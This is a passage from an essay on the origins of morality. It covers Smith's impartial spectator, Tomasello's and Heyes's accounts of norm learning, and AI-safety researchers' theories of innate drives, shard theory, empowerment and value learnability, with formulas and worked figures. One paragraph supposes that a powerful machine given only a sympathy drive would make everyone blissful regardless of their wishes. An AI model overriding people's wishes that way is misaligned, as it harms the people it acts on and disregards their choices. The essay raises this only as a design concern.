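The formula also multiplies over N parties without specifying who they are. Suppose a farmer and a customer both gain from the sale of a battery-farmed chicken. The sale is acceptable if they are the only parties, but not if the hen is a third, because a bargain has to leave every party better off and the hen would do better without it. Including the hen takes one bit, and a full list of who counts could be as short as "everything that can suffer". Specifying the parties may therefore add very little to the length of the description, but an error could reverse the verdict on nearly everything people do to animals or to people not yet born. Levine and colleagues, in their study of Hank and his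 neighbour, leave open how people decide who is an affected party.

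## Social cognition, norm learning and reasoning as the source of morality

Some philosophers and psychologists think that morality comes from general abilities, chiefly mentalizing (working out what others believe, want and intend), learning the local rules, and reasoning about them. For example, a person has to imagine being a neighbour to guess what he would want in return for letting someone paint his house blue, and people use the same ability to tell jokes, haggle and lie. On this view, the abilities themselves contain few moral opinions. Any description of human beings has to include these abilities anyway, to explain conversation and trade, so explaining morality as well might add little to its length.

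### Adam Smith's spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith based morality on sympathy, by which he meant sharing any feeling another person has, including joy and anger. Nobody can feel another person's pain directly, so Smith thought sympathy works through the imagination. A man whose brother is on the rack can only imagine himself in his brother's place and feel a weaker version of what he would feel there.

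According to Smith, people approve of someone's feeling when they imagine themselves in the same situation and find that they would feel much the same. Friends can share a widow's grief, but they could not share the grief of a man who wept for a week over a broken cup, and would think it excessive. Because people enjoy having others share their feelings, the man has a reason to calm down until his friends can sympathize with him.

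People then learn to look at their own conduct in this way. Real onlookers are often biased or badly informed, so a person imagines an impartial spectator who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome. Smith describes a European who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this, and that the man is horrified because he sees himself as the spectator would. People form general rules last, by noticing which acts they and others approve of.

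Smith's theory can explain some judgments that are hard to explain by cooperation. He thought that people sympathise even with the dead, by imagining their own living minds inside the corpse. If so, that would explain why people object to gravediggers laughing at a corpse, whether or not the body could spread disease.

However, the spectator's verdict depends on what the spectator would feel. Smith knew that parents in almost all the Greek states could leave unwanted infants to die, and that philosophers defended the practice. He blamed custom for corrupting their judgment. An Athenian would presumably have imagined a spectator who shared Athenian attitudes, and being impartial between parent and child would not have been enough to make that spectator object.

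### From partners to groups

The psychologist Michael Tomasello also begins with how people regard one another, but he adds an evolutionary history in two steps. He places the first about 400,000 years ago, when early humans had to hunt and scavenge large animals together, and the second about 150,000 years ago, as groups of modern humans grew and competed. These dates come from a critical review of his theory, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023).

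A hunter who can't eat without a partner has good reason to care whether the partner is healthy and willing to hunt with him again. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* (Tomasello, 2023) identifies the important development as joint commitment, in which each partner agrees to do their part and expects the other to do the same. The standard for chasing an antelope properly is the same whoever does the chasing, and the partners could swap roles. Tomasello thinks this leads them to regard each other as equals who deserve equal shares. Partners resent being let down and feel guilty about letting each other down.

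Later groups were too large for everyone to know everyone else. People recognised fellow members by how they dressed, spoke and prepared food, so they had a reason to conform and to make others conform. The sense of "we" that two hunters had shared extended to a whole people with its own way of doing things. From about the age of three, children protest when someone breaks a rule, even when the violation doesn't affect them. They also enforce rules they have just made up for a game.

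In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) tested the first step. Two children pulled on the ends of a rope to bring four marbles within reach, but the apparatus delivered three to one child and one to the other. The lucky child could make things equal by handing one over. In a version where three-year-olds knew they would play only once, the lucky child did this in nine of the twelve pairs that had pulled together, compared with three of the twelve pairs in which each child had pulled a separate rope. Two-year-olds shared more after collaborating in one experiment but not in another.

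The researchers gave twelve chimpanzees a similar task with grapes. One grape fell onto a see-saw, which could tip it to either animal. When both could reach the see-saw, the unlucky partner took the grape in 63 per cent of trials, and the lucky one never tipped it to its partner. When only the lucky chimpanzee could work the see-saw, it kept the grape 98 per cent of the time. In a third version, the lucky chimpanzee could not take the grape but could give it to its partner, and it did so in 17 per cent of trials. Whether the two had pulled together made no significant difference in any version.

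The third version is the most informative, because the chimpanzee lost nothing by giving. Chimpanzees also don't seem to reward helpers when they have a choice. *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* reports that semi-captive chimpanzees gave no more to a partner who had helped them get food than to a bystander. Whoever was closest to the food when it arrived tended to get more.

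Sauciuc and Persson object that such experiments make chimpanzees look more selfish than they are. Experimenters usually choose the pairs, but chimpanzees cooperate much more with partners they pick themselves. In one study, chimpanzees preferred to work alone when the reward was two pieces of banana, but overwhelmingly preferred to cooperate when it rose to three. In another, which ran for 94 sessions, competition increased at first and then gave way to steady cooperation, and dominant animals sometimes stopped freeloaders from taking food. Sauciuc and Persson think the difference between ape and human cooperation is one of degree, though they don't claim that apes cooperate as well as people do.

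Sauciuc and Persson cite a study of seven cultures in which children's most common choice in four of them was to keep every item. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* had children divide nine stickers with a puppet after tidying up, while the puppet was away. Children who had tidied up with the puppet kept an average of 5.4, and those who had worked individually kept 5.7, a difference that could easily be chance. There is decent evidence that collaboration makes young children share more equally when the partner is present, but much less evidence that they already have a settled sense of what a partner deserves.

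### Innate machinery for norms

Tomasello's second step requires people to be able to learn a group's rules, and psychologists disagree about what that learning requires. Sripada and Stich's *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006) defines a norm as a rule about what is required, permitted or forbidden that holds independently of any law or institution. People follow norms partly as ends in themselves, and tend to feel anger or blame towards those who break them.

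Their model has two innate mechanisms specialised for norms. As Stich later summarised it, the acquisition mechanism identifies the norms whose violation people nearby usually punish, works out what they require, and passes the result to the execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norms in a database, detects violations, and motivates the person to comply and to punish. The database is empty or nearly empty at birth, so a child born among people who forbid cousin marriage will store that rule but would have stored a different one elsewhere.

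Sripada and Stich argue that norms exist in every known society, including isolated ones, and that innate mechanisms would explain this. They don't count "murder is wrong" as a universal norm, because "murder" already means wrongful killing. Most societies restrict killing, assault and incest and encourage sharing, but the details vary widely. Even the ban on incest has exceptions, such as in Roman Egypt, where brothers and sisters openly married each other.

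In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes finds this argument weak. She points out that every society might have developed norms because all of them faced similar problems and had the same general abilities. The importance of norms also doesn't show that people have an innate mechanism for them. Reading is important too, but writing is much too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading.

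She also cites evidence against a mechanism that deals only with what is required or forbidden. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was "not allowed". A mechanism for detecting punished behaviour should not have been triggered by information about what was merely common.

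Heyes proposes two kinds of process instead. The first kind is inherited, unconscious and shared with many animals, and it produces what she calls compliance and enforcement. A toddler who is hugged for giving someone a toy becomes more likely to give again, just as a toddler who reaches for a toy and gets it becomes more likely to reach again. Enforcement can be equally simple. Familiar behaviour is pleasant to watch and unexpected behaviour is often unpleasant, so a child is friendlier to people who behave in familiar ways. This friendliness rewards them for doing so, even if the child doesn't intend to teach anyone.

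The second kind are conscious thoughts about what people ought to do. Heyes thinks children learn to think this way by talking to others, building on their abilities to mentalize and reason. A child who shares because sharing brings smiles gradually realises that people expect it, and that they smile or scold because of what they expect. Heyes calls this skill a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that people inherit through culture, as they inherit literacy. On her view, parents and teachers pass on the ability to think in terms of rules as well as the rules themselves.

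### Testing the two accounts

Heyes wants researchers to ask how much usable information a child's surroundings contain. If there is too little to learn a skill from, that would suggest genetic inheritance, as in Mikhail's argument for an innate moral grammar. If there is enough, and the skill varies with people's access to that information, learning is the better explanation. Researchers can look for this variation between ages, between individuals or groups in one society, between societies, and between species.

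Heyes applies this approach to children's protests. In a typical experiment, a child of two or three watches an adult use an object one way and then a puppet use it another way. Many children object, saying things like "No! It does not go like this!" Sripada and Stich's supporters can say that the child has inferred a norm. Heyes thinks the child may simply dislike the surprise, and may have learned that words like "no" and "must" get other people to change what they are doing. To test this, she suggests rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning produces the protests, these children should object when the puppet copies the adult. If they are applying a norm, the rewards should make little difference.

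These experiments were only proposals when Heyes described them. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), who have run many of the protest studies, accept much of her criticism of innate norm mechanisms but think her alternative assumes too little. They point out that many studies already control for how familiar the actions are. Heyes answers that researchers have rarely designed these controls to decide between her theory and theirs. Tomasello's finding that children enforce mere conventions only on members of their own group seems to count against her theory, because an outsider's odd behaviour should be just as surprising. She could reply that children have seen adults excuse outsiders.

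Her evidence suggests but does not establish that explicit moral thinking is cultural. Children in China begin at three to favour people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany begin at five. Children who use words like "must" and "should" more often tend to have parents who do too, but parents also pass on their genes, so this correlation alone can't separate cultural from genetic inheritance. Years of schooling predict scores on a well-known test of moral reasoning, but this may be because people who reason well stay longer at school.

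### Objections to Heyes and her answers

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that there is a gadget, and thinks that people may reason about norms as they reason about anything else, just as thinking about chess need not be a special kind of thinking. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, her reply to commentators, Heyes (2023) admits that he may be right but has a hunch that he isn't. Her hunch is based partly on evidence that people learn special sets of rules for reasoning about permission, such as "if the precondition is satisfied, the action may be taken". Most of that evidence comes from Westerners solving a single kind of logic puzzle. If Sterelny is right, the generator is even simpler than Heyes thinks, because general reasoning takes the place of the gadget.

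In *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, Vogel and Lockwood (2023) argue that a process can be general in the steps it follows but specialised in the parts of the brain that carry them out. In one experiment, macaques learned which pictures brought juice to themselves, to another monkey or to neither, and they came to prefer rewarding the other monkey over rewarding nobody. After surgeons damaged the anterior cingulate cortex, the monkeys kept this preference for the old pictures but could not acquire it for new ones, although they could still learn which pictures brought juice to themselves. Some brain tissue therefore seems to be needed specifically for learning to benefit others. Heyes accepts the point and says that her claim concerns the steps of the calculation, not where the brain carries them out.

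Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, argue that if compliance and enforcement are enough for norms, far too many species may have them. For example, female fruit flies that see others mate with males of a certain colour come to prefer that colour, and the preference spreads as a local tradition. But if norms require language, they argue, Heyes has ruled out normative animals by definition. Heyes replies that animals can have norms of the simpler, implicit kind, provided that they both comply and enforce. Flies that merely copy one another would not meet this condition, whereas vervet monkeys would if newcomers adopted a group's diet because the others rewarded them for it or punished them for eating something else.

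Monsó and Moore also ask where words like "ought" came from. "I do not like your behaviour" reports a feeling, whereas "Your behaviour is inappropriate" appeals to a standard beyond the speaker. Tomasello can say that people had already evolved a sense of what "we" do. Heyes concedes that her account needs to explain how hearing such language changes a child's thinking, but she doesn't think it needs a matching theory of how language evolved. This is her least satisfying answer, because the first people to use a word like "ought" could not have learned it from adults, as children do now. Perhaps they began with something like "nobody here likes that", which reports feelings but refers to the whole group.

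### How a child might learn to take turns

Heyes describes the path from reward to rule for giving and sharing, and it works equally well for turn-taking. Suppose that two small children want the same toy drum. At first, each grabs it. Sometimes an adult makes one of them hand it over, and then smiles. In a standard model of learning from reward, the value V that the child expects from handing over the drum changes each time according to

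$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

where r is the reward received and α is the speed of learning. If V starts at 0, the smile is worth 1 and α is 0.2, then V reaches 0.67 after five occasions. If keeping the drum is worth 0.6, the child will now hand it over without any prompting.

The child's sharing would be fragile, because a single occasion without a smile would lower V to 0.54 and the child would keep the drum. Heyes offers two explanations for how such behaviour survives. It can become a habit, or an action that people have often rewarded can become pleasant in itself, so that the child enjoys handing over the drum even when nobody is watching.

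By now the child expects the drum to change hands and gets upset when it doesn't. Through mentalizing, the child also understands that the other child is waiting and expects a go. Adults teach the words "take turns", which give the child a rule that also applies to a swing or a seat by the window. Children can and do argue at length about questions that the rule raises and smiles alone would not, such as how long a turn lasts and whether someone who arrives late has to wait for everyone else.

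*Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem* (Knofe, Engelmann and colleagues, 2019) compared pairs of five-year-olds with pairs of chimpanzees. Each child had a stamp for filling in circles on a sheet, but a short rope joined the pair's two stamps, so only one child could stamp at a time. The children took turns and ended up with about equal use. The chimpanzees, which had sticks for dipping into yoghurt, mostly did not, and one animal in a pair typically had about 76 per cent of the dips. But five of the fifteen chimpanzee pairs shared almost equally, and the three most equal pairs were all friends.

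The children's task may have encouraged equality. Each sheet had only eight circles, so a child who had filled them gained nothing by holding on, whereas a chimpanzee could keep dipping. But this doesn't explain why the children also switched more often along the way. The study doesn't show whether they were following a rule, acting from habit or, as Tomasello would expect, treating each other as equals.

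### What gives the capacities a direction

The learning formula works for any reward. If adults smiled when a child snatched the drum and hit its owner, the same five lessons would teach the child to bully. People can also use mentalizing to do harm, since a swindler has to know what his victim believes and a torturer needs to know what his victim fears most. People have used clever reasoning to justify slavery as well as to condemn it.

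The same capacities can support opposed norms in different societies. Sripada and Stich contrast the Semai of Malaysia, who forbid even insults, with the Yanomamö of South America, who permit violence to settle conflicts and admire displays of fighting spirit. Other anthropologists have disputed how violent the Yanomamö are. Children in both societies reliably learn the local norms. Differences between societies appear early, even in how children reward joint work. In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies*, children divided cookies between a character who had done more of the cooking and one who had done less. Of 39 Japanese children, 29 gave equal shares. Of 42 Chinese children, 18 did so and 19 gave more to the harder worker.

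The notation for description length shows how much the capacities leave open. If societies split evenly on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a man may hit someone who insults him, stating one society's answer takes one bit. If a share p of societies say yes, the average cost with an efficient code is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is about 0.47 when nine societies in ten agree. So 500 unrelated questions of the first kind would need 500 bits and 500 of the second about 235. Capacities that work equally well with any answer account for none of this information, nor do they explain why societies agree as often as they do.

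Someone who holds the view can accept this and claim only to explain how people come to have a morality, appealing to history to explain which one. This narrower claim is reasonable and fits Sripada and Stich's model well. But like the generator "value whatever the people around you value", it leaves a large part of the original question unanswered.

Selection between groups might supply some of the missing direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), some researchers think that competition between communities, tribes and nations has helped spread norms that make people cooperate. Heyes similarly suggests that explicit thinking about norms tends to promote cooperation because groups whose thinking did so passed it on to more descendants. This could explain why most societies restrict killing and encourage sharing among their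 own members. It gives much less reason to expect kindness to outsiders, since a group can prosper by robbing its neighbours.

Reasoning could extend concern further. A person who has to justify a rule to others can't easily say "because it suits me", and has to find a reason the others could accept from their own position. Smith's spectator requires something similar. Once people have stated a reason, others can point out that it also applies to foreigners or slaves. This creates pressure to be consistent, but someone whose reasons for sparing his own group also cover strangers can either spare them too or find a new reason to exclude them. His choice probably depends on whether he cares about the strangers at all.

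The most direct reply is to add motives to the capacities. Smith had already done this by describing people who want others to share their feelings, and who want to deserve approval as well as receive it. Tomasello's list of motives is longer and includes sympathy for those who need help, respect for equals, commitment to partners and loyalty to the group. He admits that these can conflict, and loyalty to the group favours insiders over everyone else. Even Heyes, who assumes the least, thinks that humans inherit a greater sensitivity to social rewards than other primates have, along with a tendency to attend to faces and voices. Without that sensitivity, the smile in the drum example would not reward the child, who would then have no reason to let go.

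## A few innate drives plus a lifetime of learning

Several AI researchers think all human values start from innate likes and dislikes, such as a toddler's liking for smiles. They think genes build a brain that can learn, along with reward circuitry that makes some experiences pleasant or unpleasant before any learning. Values then develop from these through experience. Two of these researchers are Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience. They disagree about what the innate rewards are, but both think a full description would take something like thousands of lines of code.

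### How much a genome can hold

DNA has four letters, so each letter carries 2 bits, and the genome's three billion letters take up 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this with a common estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses, which assumes that each synapse stores only one bit. The wiring would need nearly 17,000 times as much space as the genome has, so genes can't list the connections one by one. They have to encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience.

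*Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* doubles the figure to 1.5 gigabytes because most cells carry two sets of chromosomes, but the two sets are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. Much of the DNA may also have no function. About 80.4 per cent of it shows biochemical activity, but natural selection has preserved only about 8.2 per cent across mammals. That 8.2 per cent comes to about 62 megabytes for the whole body, including the liver and immune system, and only a small part of it can concern motivation.

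Even one per cent of the 62-megabyte genome bound is 620 times the size of the 1,000-byte specification in Yudkowsky's example, so the bound alone doesn't show that people have only a few drives. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome stores the necessary wiring in compressed form. For example, young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use artificial neural networks to study how such compression could work. Zador accepts, however, that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

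### What genes can connect to a reward

In 2022 Alex Turner, who co-developed shard theory, gave a more specific reason to expect the innate part to be simple. A girl learns what a high-status person is from school, television and her parents' behaviour at parties. Her experiences determine which of her neurons come to represent this idea, so genes cannot specify in advance a connection from those neurons to a reward. Turner thinks the same holds for thoughts about death, being swindled or cheating on a partner. Cells in the retina, by contrast, are in a predictable place, so genes can connect them to a circuit that responds to a simple pattern of light, such as the outline of a cute face.

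Turner argues that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so a connection aimed at the usual place for the idea of a person would miss in their case. Yet they care about other people too. This is his answer to the possible objection that the idea ends up in roughly the same part of everybody's brain. He first put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts at about 4 per cent, then raised it to 8 and later lowered it to 3.

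The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that by Turner's reasoning evolution could never have produced a spine or a retina, since genes have no access to those either. But a spine grows in the same place in everybody, and the problem Turner describes arises only for things whose location depends on what a person has learned.

His argument does leave indirect routes open. Cannell suggests that a crude innate detector can find its learned counterpart because the two tend to be active at the same time. According to Byrnes, the human brainstem seems to contain a detector for three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and faces trigger it. A baby could use that signal to locate the much better concept of a face that it is learning elsewhere in the brain.

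Byrnes proposes that the brain has circuits he calls "thought assessors", which an article in Asterisk explains. Each assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning parts of the brain and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as crying or laughing. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the others weaken. A baby laughs when tickled because it senses slight danger but is basically safe. The laughter assessor learns which situations have this mixture, and years later it responds to an awkward pause in a conversation. In the same way, a scientist can feel shame after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, although no innate circuit represents colleagues.

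The article says the theory's details are far from validated, but songbirds offer some support for rewards of this complexity. A young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a remembered song when it practises alone, but the same circuits suppress the error signals when it sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on a memory the bird has acquired and on who is with it. So Turner gives a good reason to expect innate triggers to be simple, but simple triggers can still strongly influence how people feel about status or death.

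### From rewards to shards

In shard theory, rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to them. A lonely boy who keeps visiting a neighbour's warm, friendly dog comes to feel drawn to dogs, though he hardly thinks about them during a maths lesson. Turner and Quintin Pope call this kind of context-dependent influence a shard. Once the boy can plan, the shard affects his plans too. At thirty he may turn down a flat because the lease forbids pets, even though reading a lease has never been rewarding for him.

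According to CHAI, the theory explains a range of human biases and quirks. For example, a man might give fifty pounds after seeing one child's photograph, then decide the next day that ten thousand other children had a stronger claim to the money. On this account, the photograph activates one shard and calm reflection activates another. This is plausible, but one can explain any inconsistency by supposing that a person has two shards. To test the theory, researchers would need to predict a person's shards from their history of rewards.

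The theory also explains little about which experiences are rewarding in the first place. Pope and Turner call the innate circuitry "crude", and a complete generating description would have to specify what that circuitry contains.

### Byrnes's social drives

Byrnes has tried to work this out for social life. His series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem contains specific rules for specific needs, which programmers call business logic. When an animal is undernourished, for example, this subsystem produces hunger, makes food more rewarding and reduces fertility. It also supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem, which is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn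 to make friends.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes estimates that humans have dozens of innate drives. He thinks one circuit accounts for much of social behaviour and produces four kinds of reward. The kind of reward depends on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| How the person sees the other | The other is not thinking about the person | The other is thinking about the person |
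|---|---|---|
| As a friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting the other to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting the other's good opinion |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting the other to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

These rewards don't require the other person to be present, because the brain also produces them in response to thoughts. Byrnes compares this with how people react to a big spider. They find it unpleasant to believe the spider is near, even when they can't see it, so they keep avoiding it. If only the sight were unpleasant, they would learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. In the same way, someone can feel bad about a friend suffering in another country.

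Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but they can also get rid of the unpleasant feeling of seeing it by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the victim is an enemy or doesn't matter. The same drive could lead to both charity and indifference to slaves, depending on what people pay attention to and what the people around them think.

Approval Reward has a wider range of effects. According to *Social drives 2* (2025), it makes people seek credit, avoid blame, want status and follow norms, and the norms can be almost anything, from honesty to baggy jeans. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they want the approval of people they admire. Imagining their approval is also slightly rewarding. Byrnes guesses that some people do so 10,000 times a day, and he thinks pride comes from this.

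A commenter pointed out that the drive doesn't obviously explain why people punish others for breaking harmless norms. Unless onlookers already expect people to punish what they dislike, punishing a liar won't show them that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could begin without any norms. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. People learn from such quarrels that anger reveals what a person cares about. Someone who admires an honest friend can then win that friend's approval by getting angry at liars. The answer is ingenious, but Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out how a disagreement over dinner would lead Alice to see her sister as an enemy.

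*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what would happen if engineers gave a machine such drives. It suggests that sympathy alone would lead a powerful machine to make everyone blissful whether they wanted it or not. In humans, Approval Reward works against this by making people proud of being honest and of respecting others' wishes. If this is right, these two drives could explain why people want others to be happy but object to a world of brains wired up for pleasure. The paper also warns that human drives have always operated in a human body and culture, and might lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

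The circuit is hypothetical. Byrnes sketched it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and as far as he knows, nobody has found the groups of neurons that are supposed to mark people as friends or enemies. His general division of the brain has better evidence. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, report that in mice the greatest variety of neurons is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types. They conclude that the deep regions hold a long list of separately evolved rules. However, many of those rules control functions such as swallowing, which requires precise timing of dozens of muscles, so the number of cell types is weak evidence of how many rules concern values.

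### Cannell's case for empowerment

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell proposes a much shorter list. He argues that most human motivation comes from a drive for empowerment, roughly meaning having many future options. Natural selection favours reproduction, but a newborn cannot plan for something so many years away. Options are useful for almost any distant goal, and an animal can start gaining them right away. Cannell derives curiosity, fun, and the desires for knowledge, wealth and status from this drive. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the empathy and love that bind people to family and allies.

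Klyubin and colleagues gave empowerment a mathematical definition in 2005. In a version that later researchers often use, it is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

where A is a sequence of actions, S is the state of the world afterwards, and I is the number of bits that A and S share. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If nothing happens by chance, this is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A prisoner who can reach four states has 2 bits of empowerment, and a key that gives access to 64 raises it to 6 bits. Simulated agents that follow approximations of this formula move to the centres of rooms, use keys and escape from predators without any other goal.

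The formula needs a lot of interpretation before it describes a human motive. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so on the simplest reading we already have that power. He would count only states that an agent could feasibly work out how to reach. But someone tearing up a telephone directory can also produce a vast number of different arrangements of paper, and we wouldn't call that power. We also have to specify which differences between states matter, and that may bring back some of the values the formula was supposed to explain.

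In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes also thinks Cannell's exceptions should include raising children and helping relatives as well as sex. He doubts that infants can calculate which actions will empower them, and says that even adults often gain power without understanding how. For example, a man with a quick temper gains influence because people avoid provoking him, but he gets angry because that is his personality. Byrnes therefore thinks people have many separate drives, such as a fear of heights, that together approximate a drive for empowerment. On this view, empowerment explains very little, since one could equally say that the fear of heights approximates a drive for reproductive success.

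Cannell replies that infants do learn from a general signal that rewards information and control. A baby learning to move its limbs is trying to control hidden causes of what it experiences, and its parents' beliefs are hidden causes too. The child therefore learns to influence what other people think, and a desire for status follows without a separate drive. Byrnes, however, strongly believes there is an innate drive for status.

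They disagree in a similar way about why people like certain landscapes. Young children from different countries tend to prefer photographs of savannas with trees. Byrnes suspects that a simple innate calculation on what the eyes see makes some scenes pleasant, because animals that had to learn where to live by trial and error would often die before they learned. Cannell thinks people like a view because it is informative. Byrnes asks why anyone would then still enjoy a river they have seen from the same window for three years. Cannell answers that the light and weather keep changing, and that the river suggests places to explore. Landscape preferences can't settle the question, because Cannell's answers are so flexible and Byrnes's calculation is unspecified.

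Byrnes's general argument is stronger, because even an accurate summary of what drives achieve doesn't describe the drives. If "thousands of lines" means 5,000 lines of 40 characters, the description is about 200 kilobytes long. That would easily fit into the genome, but it is 200 times the size of the specification Yudkowsky imagined. An exact version would probably be longer, since Byrnes's figure is for pseudocode, which is informal code written for human readers.

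### Would a few channels make values learnable?

A LessWrong post from 2026 argues that machines can learn human values only because human motivation passes through a small number of channels, such as the signals in Byrnes's steering subsystem. If behaviour depended on a thousand separate quantities, an observer would need an impossible amount of evidence to infer them. Passing motivation through so few channels loses information, and the post suggests that this makes human values inconsistent.

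The post supports this with a theorem by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about a learner that watches an expert. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of k features of each situation. The learner will probably do almost as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where ε is the acceptable loss of total reward, γ is how much a reward keeps its value for each step of delay, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a thousand features require 21 billion demonstrations and ten features require 120 million. The ratio is 177, which fits the post's figures of at least 20 billion demonstrations and a reduction of about 200 times.

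The arithmetic is therefore fine, but the theorem shows only that 21 billion demonstrations are enough. It doesn't show that a learner needs them, as the post assumes, and in fact far fewer will do. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. If the learner knows the average total of each feature to within ε, its estimate of the expert's total reward is then also within ε. By a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, the number of demonstrations sufficient for this is

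$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}$$

or about 5.3 million for a thousand features and 3.0 million for ten. A learner that reproduces these averages will do about as well as the expert whatever the weights are. Having few features thus reduces the evidence needed by less than half, rather than 177 times.

The theorem also takes the features as given. If one of the ten is "my friend is pleased with me", the learner must already be able to recognise friends and pleasure, just as a single direction for "goodness" inside a language model depends on everything else the model has learned. So a description with few dimensions can still be very long. The number of dimensions may not be small, either. Chen and Macosko call the innate reward function high-dimensional, and Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds to thousands of thought assessors, each with its own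 signal.

### What experience adds

Every theory of this kind faces the objection that a short reward function doesn't limit how long a description is needed for the values a brain learns under it. The objection is weak for chess, because the rules supply both the goal and the experience to learn from. The program AlphaZero developed superhuman strategies by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. A short program could therefore reproduce everything AlphaZero learned, given the same random numbers.

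A person's experience doesn't come from a page of rules. A Finn and a Korean may have identical reward circuitry and each love the poetry of their own language. If there are about 7,000 languages, naming the right one takes only 13 bits, but saying what either of them loves in a particular poem requires much of the language itself, and none of that information is in the drives.

The commenter who raised the objection thinks human values would tend to be fairly simple even if the genome had unlimited space, because any effective learning method has to favour simple patterns. But this tendency comes from the way brains learn, so a short list of innate drives doesn't explain it.

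Byrnes's theory suggests another limit, because he holds that the brain unlearns any desire that stops predicting reward. On this view, a miser who never spends his money must still get some reward from it, perhaps by imagining how others would admire his fortune. If Byrnes is right, drives keep correcting what experience has taught, and two people with the same drives can't come to want arbitrarily different things. Nobody has measured how strong this correction is.

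The objection also has less force against an account of what humans in general value. Frankena's list includes friendship and beauty, but not particular friends or Finnish poems. A description at that level can leave out most of what distinguishes one life from another. What remains depends on experiences that nearly everyone has, such as having a body and being looked after as a child. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out that genes don't have to encode information that the environment reliably supplies. A short set of drives could therefore explain much of Frankena's list, provided the description doesn't also have to specify a normal human childhood.

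### Heritable values

Miller thinks that shard theory leaves too little for genes to do. He argues that it traces differences in people's values to upbringing and culture, whereas studies of twins show that genes account for a good part of them. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait correlates at 0.50 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins, the usual estimate of heritability is

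$$h^2 = 2(0.50 - 0.30) = 0.40$$

which means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in that population. The family environment that twins share accounts for another 10 per cent. The other half comes from errors of measurement and from whatever makes identical twins differ.

Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and the shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. The main personality traits, which Miller connects with values such as friendliness and new experiences, are about 40 per cent heritable. He reports mild to moderate heritability for many traits closer to values, including political and religious traits.

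He adds that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall with age. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. One study also found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that people differ in their values only because they grew up in different families, but much weaker evidence against a short list of drives, because people can have the same drives in different strengths. A girl who inherits a strong need for approval, for example, may grow up to care more about convention than her sister. If there were fifty drives, each with sixteen possible strengths, recording one person's settings would take only 200 bits.

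Learning can also make heritability rise with age. Byrnes suggests that people try out many ways of living and keep those that suit their innate dispositions. A sociable person born into a quiet family has little choice of company at five but much more at twenty-five. Genes therefore influence the adult more than the child, even though they work through experience.

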